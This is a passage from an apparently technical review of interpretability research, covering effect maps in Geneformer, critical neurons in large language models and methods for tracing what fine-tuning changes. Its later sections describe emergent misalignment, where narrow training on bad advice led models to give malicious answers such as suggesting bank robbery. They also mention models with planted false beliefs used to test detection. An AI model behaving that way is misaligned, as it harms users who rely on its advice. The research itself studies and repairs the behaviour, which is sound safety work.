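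The most demanding check is to predict all the downstream changes a new intervention will cause before running it. In the four-variable network, the row for u is 2, 3 and 5, so lowering u from 1 to 0.5 should lower a by 1, b by 1.5 and c by 2.5. In a real model, the prediction should also be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as the average pattern for other components in the same layer. Some units respond to almost any disturbance, so a prediction that ignores the source could still correlate well with the result.

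MIB includes a narrower version of this test, which uses a hypothesis about a variable inside the model to predict how an intervention will change one output, rather than a pattern across many units. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 does not. If certain features store the carry, copying their values from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. With the best method and layer, such predictions were right 65% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma-2-2B.

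Two studies from earlier sections come closer. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influences in an attribution graph with the measured changes in later features, and Ahmad and colleagues used the effects at three doses to predict those at two others. Mahale fixed the analysis plan and decision rules before the main run, and the results contradicted one of the registered hypotheses. The plan covered agreement between circuits, though, and not the effects of a new intervention.

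## Do a few components really drive many downstream units and behaviours?

One of the fullest effect maps published so far is of Geneformer, the 18-layer single-cell model introduced earlier. Kendiukhov ablated 4,065 features in layer 5, one at a time, and measured how the features in layers 6, 11 and 17 responded in 20 cells. Those three layers have 13,824 features in total, so the map covers about 56 million source-target pairs. The effect was large and consistent enough to count as an edge in 1,393,850 of those pairs, or 2.5%.

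The median source reached 284 later features, about 2% of the total, so it is ordinary in this model for a component to change a few hundred later units. The most influential source reached 2,138, or about 15%, and only eight sources reached none.

### How concentrated is the influence?

Kendiukhov calls the distribution of reach heavy-tailed and compares it to scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have a very large share of the connections. In the map, 72 features (1.8%) had more than 1,000 edges each. The 20 largest had 32,044 edges in total, and the other 52 had between 1,001 and 1,327 each. The 72 hubs therefore account for 6% to 7% of all edges. That is about four times an equal share, but the remaining features account for about 93% of the edges.

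The edge counts in a scale-free network follow a power law, which allows extremely large hubs. Kendiukhov reports no fit to a power law, and a lognormal distribution, in which such hubs are rarer, matches the published figures well. The table compares those figures with a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) that has the same mean and median as the map.

| | Geneformer map | Lognormal curve |
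|---|---|---|
| Features with more than 500 edges | 18.7% | 18% |
| Features with more than 1,000 edges | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Largest number of edges | 2,138 | About 2,500 |
| Share of edges from the top 72 features | 6–7% | 7% |

On the lognormal curve, the top 27% of features, or about 1,100, account for half the edges. Some features therefore reach many more units than others, but no small group of them accounts for most of the edges.

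Some hubs may also have a wide reach only because they are active often or strongly, so removing them changes the residual stream more. The study does not adjust for this. Kendiukhov suggests that the model may be fragile if its hubs are damaged, but did not ablate the hubs together to test this.

The study also reports that eight of the top 20 hubs (40%) have no biological label because they match no known process in the databases Kendiukhov used. A search limited to labelled features would have missed them. But 46% of all features lack a label, so unlabelled features are not unusually common among the hubs.

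### How far the effects travel

The number of edges falls with distance from the source feature. Kendiukhov's companion study had already traced 30 labelled features from the same layer, using 200 cells instead of 20. The table gives the average number of edges per source feature in both studies.

| Later layer | All 4,065 features, 20 cells | 30 labelled features, 200 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 171 | 191 |
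| 11 | 109 | – |
| 17 | 63 | 62 |

Chance probably doesn't explain most of the edges. With only 20 cells, the 4% false-positive rate calculated earlier would give about 550 chance edges per source, more than the median reach. With 200 cells, chance edges should almost disappear, yet the averages hardly differ. However, the two sets of features differ, and the exhaustive study has no randomised control.

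The companion study also traced 30 features from each of three other layers. Kendiukhov describes hubs in the first layer, layer 0, as broadcasting to the rest of the network, because the largest of them reached 8,028 later features. But the share of later features reached, which is the fairer comparison between layers, gives a different picture:

| Source layer | Average reach | Share of later features | Largest reach | Share of later features |
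|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,459 | 3.1% | 8,028 | 10% |
| 5 | 1,389 | 2.5% | 4,703 | 9% |
| 11 | 1,033 | 3.7% | 3,536 | 13% |
| 15 | 615 | 6.7% | 3,257 | 35% |

By share, the broadest source is in layer 15, near the end of the network.

Several target features in layer 16 each changed in response to 88 to 93 of the 120 ablations, so seeing one of them change gives a researcher little help in finding the source.

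The companion study reports 52,116 edges overall, but its counts for the four source layers add up to 164,872. The exhaustive study attributes the 52,116 edges to 30 features instead of 120, and uses that figure to claim a 27-fold expansion.

### Ablating several features together

To see whether effects add up, Kendiukhov ablated eight groups of three features, with one feature in each group from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven groups, all three features related to the same biological process. The measure was

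ratio = size of the joint effect / sum of the sizes of the separate effects

The ratio averaged 0.59 for those seven groups, compared with 0.74 for pairs of features in the earlier work. Of 5,000 effects on features in layer 17, 94% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and only seven were larger.

Kendiukhov concludes that the features are redundant and that the model has no logic gates requiring several of them at once. But the two gates described earlier show the opposite pattern. The product gate needs both inputs and has a ratio of ½, while the max gate needs only one of its inputs and has a joint effect larger than the sum. A ratio below 1 is therefore not evidence of redundancy, and it doesn't rule out gates that need several inputs.

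Two simpler explanations are also possible. Ablating a feature in layer 0 may weaken the features in layers 5 and 11, in which case the sum counts part of the effect twice. And if one ablation has already switched a target off, another can't lower it further. About 80% of the edges in the companion study were reductions, so this limit could matter often. Whatever the cause, one can't add up the reach of several hubs to find how much they control together.

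### Specificity and limits of the Geneformer map

A far-reaching feature may still affect some things much more than others. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, ablated 50 labelled features in layer 11 and measured how the model's output changed for each gene. Ablating the median feature changed the output for genes that matched its label 2.36 times as much as for other genes, and the ratio was above 10 for 12% of the features.

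The edges in the companion study are harder to interpret. About 53% of the edges between labelled features connected two features that shared a biological label, which Kendiukhov considers far above chance. But many features have a long list of labels, and some connected pairs shared more than 100, so random pairs might often share a label too. The 53% needs to be compared with a measured rate for random pairs.

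Even a clear causal link inside Geneformer doesn't establish that the same link exists in a cell. Kendiukhov compared the model's features with experiments in real cells that suppressed individual transcription factors, which are proteins that switch genes on or off. Only 3 of 48 factors produced a response specific to the genes they regulate.

All three papers have the same sole author. The exhaustive map covers one source layer in one model and uses cells from one laboratory line. The autoencoder for layer 5 captures 84.6% of the variation in activations, so the map leaves out any effects of the rest. The tracing took 17.7 hours on a laptop, so an independent group could check the main result without much computing power.

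### Critical neurons in language models

In language models, a handful of neurons can matter to almost everything the model does. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the smallest set of neurons whose loss would break a model. Their method, which they presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, has two stages:

1. Add random noise to the vectors for the input tokens 100 times, and rank the neurons by how much their activations change on average.
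2. Set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until the model's perplexity is at least ten times its original value.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

The search found between 3 and 45 critical neurons per model, with a median of 5, in 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Most were in early or late layers, in the last step of an MLP. The table shows results on Wikipedia text.

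| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The damaged Gemma and Llama models did worse than random guessing among 100,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of 100,000. When asked for the capital of France, the damaged Llama model produced a row of backslashes. It scored zero on all seven benchmarks in Qin and colleagues' comparison, including tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

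Qin and colleagues found the same total failure in two other models of about 70 billion parameters. Some models were more robust. In Qwen2.5-32B, for example, the 45 neurons raised perplexity about 14-fold, and the search found no set of up to 1,000 neurons that raised it 100-fold. The often-quoted proportion of 3 neurons in 1.1 billion is uncertain because the paper does not explain how it counts neurons.

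The choice of text hardly affected which neurons the search picked out. In one 70-billion-parameter model, it found the same three neurons for 16 texts in five languages. Such neurons also stayed critical after further training. In Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing the same three neurons raised perplexity from 5.5 to about 51,000 in the original model and from 6.5 to about 22,000 in the chat version.

### A sudden collapse

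Damage did not build up gradually as Qin and colleagues removed more neurons. They tested every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B:

| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | 1,590,000 |

The four separate increases add up to only 1.6, so an effect map built from single ablations would have made all four neurons look unimportant. As in the max gate, any one of the four is enough to keep the model working. Mueller knew of no full case of overdetermination in a large language model. These neurons are nearly one, but removing any of them alone still has a small effect.

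In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the activations of the seven critical neurons raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, but reducing them to 30% of their original size raised it to about 2,200, and zeroing them raised it to 3.85 million. Reversing their signs at full size raised it only to 26. The model seems to depend more on the size of these activations than on their sign.

Researchers had found similar weak points before. According to Qin and colleagues, work in 2021 showed that disabling a few unusually large weights could badly damage a language model. In 2024, researchers described "massive activations", very large values that persist at fixed positions across layers, and others linked them to the gated design of modern MLPs. Researchers studying "super weights" then found that changing a single weight in the last step of an MLP could severely harm a model.

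Qin and colleagues argue that critical neurons are something different, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors, but it doesn't show that the neurons' activations are of ordinary size. Qin and colleagues themselves suggest a possible link to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

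### Destroying a function and carrying information

A component can be essential to a behaviour without carrying any information about it. Suppose an output is y = s × x, where x depends on the prompt and s is always 1. Setting s to zero makes y zero on every prompt, so s looks like the most important component in the network. But copying s from one prompt to another never changes y, because s is the same for both.

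| Intervention | Effect of s | Effect of x |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | y becomes 0 | y becomes 0 |
| Copy from another prompt | None | y takes the other prompt's value |

Patching between prompts can distinguish s from x, unlike zero ablation, because any difference in y between two runs must come from x. Qin and colleagues zeroed and rescaled the critical neurons but did not patch them between prompts, so their results don't show whether the neurons behave more like s or like x. The neurons' stability across texts and languages suggests s. If so, they are unlikely to be the source of a particular change in behaviour, even though destroying them changes every behaviour.

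### Representations that many computations use

The opposite case would be a representation that many computations read, each using it differently. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such representations in Anthropic's Claude models. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes information available for speech and reasoning by putting it in a shared workspace that many processes can read. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences.

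They looked for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J = average of ∂(final residual stream at position t′) / ∂(residual stream at layer ℓ, position t)

over about a thousand prompts and all positions t′ from t onward. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts picks out what a direction usually does, rather than its effect in a single context.

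To test a direction, the researchers swapped one concept for another. If an activation h contains an amount c₁ of the "France" direction v₁ and an amount c₂ of the "China" direction v₂, the swap gives

h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂

and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Applying the same swap to prompts about France's capital, language and continent made the model answer with China's.

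Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the predicted answer the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling its strength raised this to 101 (53%). The swap worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, and it tended to fail when the original concept was weakly present.

The directions also carried intermediate steps that the model never wrote down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer to 6. On 50 similar two-step questions, this kind of swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

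### Is the effect specific to these directions?

Gurnee and colleagues split the representations of various concepts into the part that lies along these word directions, which made up only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They rescaled both parts to the same size, so that neither would have more effect just because it was larger, and then swapped each in turn while the model was naming an item it had been told to think of. Swapping the part along the word directions moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

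The swaps affected some tasks and not others. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

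Removing the directions altogether gave the same kind of contrast. At each token, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions from a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero and seriously impaired translation and summarising, but barely affected multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements. The model could still write fluently, unlike after the loss of critical neurons.

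The researchers chose directions for their average influence on the model's words, so it isn't surprising that the directions influence what the model reports. The effects on unspoken reasoning and the lack of effect on other tasks are more informative, because choosing directions this way doesn't guarantee either.

These directions are also not a small, fixed set of components, because there is one for every token in the vocabulary, and in the middle layers they span most of the residual stream. Only about 25 are active at a typical position, and they account for at most 10% of the variance, but which ones are active changes with the text. The method also misses concepts that need more than one token, which may partly explain the weak results on some tasks.

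### Comparing the three cases

The three lines of research use "few" and "many" in different ways:

| | What is few | What is many | Is the effect specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer hubs | 72 of 4,065 features | More than 1,000 later features each | Unclear; some targets respond to most ablations |
| Critical neurons | 3 to 45 neurons | Nearly every language task | No; the output becomes meaningless |
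| Word directions | About 25 active at a time | Several questions about the same concept | Yes; the answer often changes to the predicted one |

Critical neurons are the clearest case of many behaviours depending on a few fixed components, but there is little evidence that these neurons determine the content of the model's output. The word directions do help determine that content, but the few that are active change from prompt to prompt. The Geneformer hubs affect many downstream units but account for only a small part of the total influence.

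The studies also measured different things. The Geneformer map counts changes in later features but doesn't show which hubs, if any, have a large effect on the model's output. The experiments on language models measured answers and perplexity but didn't count how many later units each intervention changed. The studies therefore don't establish that components affecting many later units also have broad effects on behaviour, though the two may often go together.

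## Can the broad effects of fine-tuning be traced to a few changed parts?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset. It can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the new data, so researchers want to know whether a few internal changes cause the rest. Answering this is harder than comparing two prompts, because training can alter the computation in every layer. A change in one layer also affects all later layers, where its effects mix with the changes that start there.

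### New and inherited changes

Suppose fine-tuning turns a layer f into f′, while changes in earlier layers turn its input h into h′. Adding and subtracting f(h′), the old layer's output on the new input, splits the total change exactly:

f′(h′) − f(h) = [f′(h′) − f(h′)] + [f(h′) − f(h)]

The first bracket is the new part, which comes from the layer's own weights. The second is the inherited part, which the old layer would also have produced from the changed input.

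A simple network has a first layer that computes 2x and a second layer that computes 4h, where h is the first layer's output. Fine-tuning changes the first layer to 3x and leaves the second alone. If x is 1, the first layer's output rises from 2 to 3, and the second layer's output rises from 8 to 12. Given an input of 3, the second layer outputs 12 both before and after fine-tuning, so its new part is 12 − 12 = 0. Its inherited part is 12 − 8 = 4. A ranking by size of change would put the second layer first, although fine-tuning did not alter it.

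A researcher can split the change at every layer by running both models, then feeding each layer of the base model the input that the same layer received in the fine-tuned model. This second step takes about as much computation as one more ordinary run.

The split depends on the order of the changes if the layer's own weights change too. Suppose fine-tuning also changes the second layer from 4h to 5h, so that the output rises from 8 to 15:

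| Order | New part | Inherited part |
|---|---|---|
| Change the input, then the layer | 15 − 12 = 3 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Change the layer, then the input | 10 − 8 = 2 | 15 − 10 = 5 |

The formula above uses the order in the top row. Both rows add up to 7, but their entries differ by 1 because the two changes interact.

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem for causal models in general, such as explaining why a retailer's average stock has fallen. Each variable has a mechanism that determines it from its direct causes. The method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one after another, and records how much each replacement changes the quantity of interest. Because each effect depends on the order of replacement, the method averages over all possible orders, which gives Shapley values. In the example, the first layer gets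 4.5 and the second gets 2.5.

For a language model, the quantity could be the share of answers that are harmful, and the mechanisms could be its layers. Researchers have the weights from before and after fine-tuning, so unlike the retailer, they don't have to estimate the mechanisms from data. But a large model has too many combinations of old and new layers to test, so they could only sample the orders in which the layers can be replaced.

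### Crosscoders and false new features

Most comparisons of models start from features instead of layers. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. For each input, it computes a single list of feature activations zⱼ and uses it to reconstruct both models' activations at one layer:

base activation ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant

fine-tuned activation ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ(fine-tuned) + constant

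Each feature has two directions, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model. If the base direction has zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that a feature can look new in the fine-tuned model when the base model already has it. Standard crosscoders give each feature a direction in each model and train with an L1 penalty, which adds the feature's activation times the sum of the two directions' lengths to the loss. This penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature with activation 1 contributes 0.3 in the base model and 2 in the fine-tuned one. If the loss is the squared error plus the lengths, the best lengths are 0 and 1.5. The feature then looks absent from the base model, even though it contributes 0.3 there.

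The penalty also does not discourage the crosscoder from splitting a shared feature into two identical copies, one to reconstruct the base model and one to reconstruct the fine-tuned model. The total penalty is the same as for a single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with directions that matched exactly.

Minder and colleagues tested for false new features by measuring how well each feature's fine-tuned direction explained the activations of both models. For the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, the L1 crosscoder had found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most failed the test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch instead of penalising length, and most of its chat-only features passed.

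They also added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. For a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions over the first few tokens, while the other half closed 6%. But over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all its features together, so a list of changed features can leave out much of the change in behaviour.

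In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues describe another problem. Features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The dictionary has limited space, and a shared feature reduces the error for both models, so an exclusive feature has to cover more to reduce the total error as much. When the researchers reserved some features for shared content and gave them a weaker sparsity penalty, most of the exclusive features became interpretable.

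### Features of narrow fine-tuning

The competition for space is worse after narrow fine-tuning, which may add only a small, rare change to the activations. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference between the two models:

delta loss = ‖(fine-tuned activation − base activation) − Σⱼ zⱼ [dⱼ(fine-tuned) − dⱼ(base)]‖²

Only the 80% of features not reserved for shared content can contribute to the sum. The training text also includes each model's answers to random prompts, which makes the differences easier to detect.

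Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with planted behaviours, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of hinting at a secret word. For each model, they took the three features whose lengths in the fine-tuned version most exceeded their lengths in the original. They then steered with each feature by adding or subtracting its direction as the model ran. In all ten models, at least one of the three features affected the planted behaviour. An earlier crosscoder with reserved shared features succeeded on six models, and one with BatchTopK alone on four. When they compared two identical copies of a model, no feature stood out.

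None of these methods shows where a change began. In the two-layer example, a crosscoder placed after the second layer would find a difference even though only the first layer had changed. Minder and colleagues add that crosscoders can't distinguish a feature created by training from an old feature that has become active in new situations.

### Swapping weights instead of activations

To find where a change began, a researcher can swap weights between the base and fine-tuned models. Patching activations between the models is not enough, because a component's activation includes both changes that began in that component and changes inherited from earlier ones. The table shows the output of the two-layer network for x = 1 when only the first layer has changed, from 2x to 3x. The base network outputs 8 and the fine-tuned network outputs 12.

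| Intervention | On the first layer | On the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the base activation into the fine-tuned network | 8 | 8 |
| Copy the base weights into the fine-tuned network | 8 | 12 |
| Copy the fine-tuned activation into the base network | 12 | 12 |
| Copy the fine-tuned weights into the base network | 12 | 8 |

Swapping activations gives the same result for both layers, but swapping weights singles out the first.

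*Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of this test called dynamic weight grafting. It can use the fine-tuned weights for chosen components at chosen tokens and the base weights everywhere else. The grafted component takes the current residual stream as input, so the graft does not overwrite earlier results.

Researchers fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films, then asked the models to name an actor's co-star. An answer counted as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all the fine-tuned accuracy, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none.

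Grafting only one of the two places was sometimes enough to produce the correct answer. Grafting only the last token gave 53% accuracy in Gemma, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. Grafting only the first name gave 28% in GPT2-XL. Nief and colleagues conclude that a model can add the new fact to its representation of the actor, recall it just before answering, or do both.

The researchers then looked for the components responsible for recall. Models that learn "A starred with B" often can't recall the fact in reverse, so they trained one model on both directions and another on only one. They moved parts of the two-way model into the one-way model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the missing ability came from the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers, together with the matrices that write the attention heads' results to the residual stream.

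The new facts depended on a few token positions, but on many weights in several layers. The experiments used synthetic facts and tried only some of the possible grafts. Mixed models also sometimes fell back on common words such as "the", so a failed graft may mean the parts did not work well together.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

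In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

To find the cause, they applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to a middle layer of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most, steered with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. The rise in its activation also separated every misaligned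 model they examined from every aligned one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters, including malicious ones, during its original training. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character because this makes those answers more likely. The character then affects answers on other subjects.

This explains how a narrow dataset could have broad effects, but one feature doesn't account for all of them. Training on obviously wrong advice mostly raised features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice raised a feature for understatement. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways, and steering with any single feature did not reproduce any model's full pattern of misbehavior.

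The rise in the persona feature also needs explaining. Wang and colleagues measured it at one middle layer, so it could come from changed weights in any layer up to that point. In the terms used above, they did not separate the new part of the rise from the inherited part.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined the text from which models might have learned such features. In four openly available models, fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Steering aligned models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories of villains and domination. But text on these themes was not enough to cause emergent misalignment, and they conclude that the structure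 or machine-written phrasing of the training answers also matters.

### A source known by design

One way to be sure where a change starts is to let training alter only one part of the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. In a rank-1 adapter, the addition to a weight matrix W is the product of two vectors:

W′ = W + b aᵀ

For an input x, the matrix's output changes by (a · x)b. The change always lies along b, and its size depends on x.

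According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with adapters as small as rank 1 on a single weight matrix. All the other weights stayed the same, so every change in later layers' activations came from the change to that matrix. This is the strongest evidence that one small change can have broad effects on behaviour. It doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning, which can alter every layer, also works through one small change.

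Soligo and colleagues looked for common directions in models fine-tuned separately on different kinds of bad advice. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), the misaligned models had similar directions, and a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another. This suggests that different fine-tunings converge on similar representations, but the models could reach those representations through different components.

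### Do the same heads matter in different models?

Haseeb and Tahir therefore looked for shared attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each fine-tuned model, they calculated a direction at layer 23 as the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then copied the output of each of the 368 heads in earlier layers from the fine-tuned model into the base model, one at a time, and measured how far this turned the base model's layer 23 activations towards that direction.

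Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models. If each top five were drawn at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be about 1 in 1,000. However, Haseeb and Tahir used the same pairs of answers from the medical model for all three models, which may have made the directions more alike.

They next restored each model's top five heads to their base outputs while the model wrote answers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

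| Fine-tuned on | No heads restored | Top five restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones. Restoring the top five heads did not make the answers less coherent, so the drop in misalignment was not just a result of damaging the model. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

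Copying the five heads' fine-tuned outputs into the base model had a smaller effect than the reverse. It produced about 22% of the turn towards the misaligned direction for medical advice, 48% for finance and 52% for sports. Haseeb and Tahir did not test whether this made the base model write misaligned answers.

They ranked only attention heads, although their adapters changed both the attention modules and the MLPs. They also swapped activations, so a head could have scored highly because it passed on a change from an earlier MLP. They note that layer 23 is a convenient place to trace misalignment, but not necessarily where it first arises.

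### Repairing a model with 17 heads

In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher obtained a more complete repair but could not reproduce the damage. The experiment used versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that others had fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. In the Qwen model, a search over heads and slices of MLPs selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. The researcher replaced these heads' activations with the base model's and had another language model judge the answers to 36 medical questions, without telling it which method had produced each one.

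| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads restored | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

The direction was the average difference between the two models' activations on medical prompts. Adding it to the base model seemed to install the bad behaviour, judging only by multiple-choice scores. The score for safe answers over unsafe ones fell from 25.1 to −0.2, while adding a random direction of the same size lowered it only to 19.9.

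The written answers did not show the same effect. The base model answered 14 of 15 questions safely and none unsafely. It answered nine safely and two unsafely with the extracted direction added, and 12 safely and one unsafely with the random direction added, a difference of only one unsafe answer.

Kassem and colleagues got the opposite result with versions of the same two base models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. A single direction from Delta-Crosscoder induced misalignment in the base models, but was less effective at removing it from the fine-tuned ones. Their direction came from a learned dictionary instead of an average difference, and they tested general misalignment as well as medical advice. Either of these might explain the disagreement, so failing to install bad medical advice with one direction doesn't show that no direction can do it.

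The 17-head experiment also compared two different kinds of intervention, since the successful repair used heads and the failed attempt to cause the behaviour used a direction. The matching test would have been to copy the 17 heads' activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model, which the researcher did not do. The main experiment used one random seed and few questions, though a similar repair in Llama raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30.

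### What a repair shows about the source

Restoring the 17 heads shows that most of the bad advice depended on their outputs, but not that the changed weights are in those heads. In the two-layer example, restoring the second layer's activation completely repaired the output, even though only the first layer had changed.

The 17 heads may be in the same position as that second layer. The researcher describes the adapter as a rank-1 change to MLP weights. If that is right, the heads had the same weights in both models, and all the differences in their outputs came from upstream changes. But the search began by ranking components by how much the adapter had changed them, and unchanged heads would all have scored zero, so it is unclear whether training altered these heads. Across the components, the size of the weight change had a slightly negative rank correlation (−0.167) with the effect on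 behaviour.

A direct test would keep the fine-tuned model's residual stream but run the 17 heads with their base weights. If the answers became safe, the heads' own changed weights would be necessary for the behaviour. If they stayed unsafe, the heads would mostly be passing on changes from earlier layers. Copying the heads' fine-tuned weights into the base model would test whether those weights alone are enough to cause the behaviour.

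If adding the heads' changes to the base model failed to cause the bad advice, that would not rule the heads out as a source either. If the bad advice needs two changes together, as in the product gate, undoing either one removes it, but adding only one to the base model doesn't produce it.

Retraining can also repair a model without reversing the original change. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on good examples. Secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%. After longer training, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the health advice mainly suppressed the broad misalignment, while the secure code did more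 to reverse the original training.
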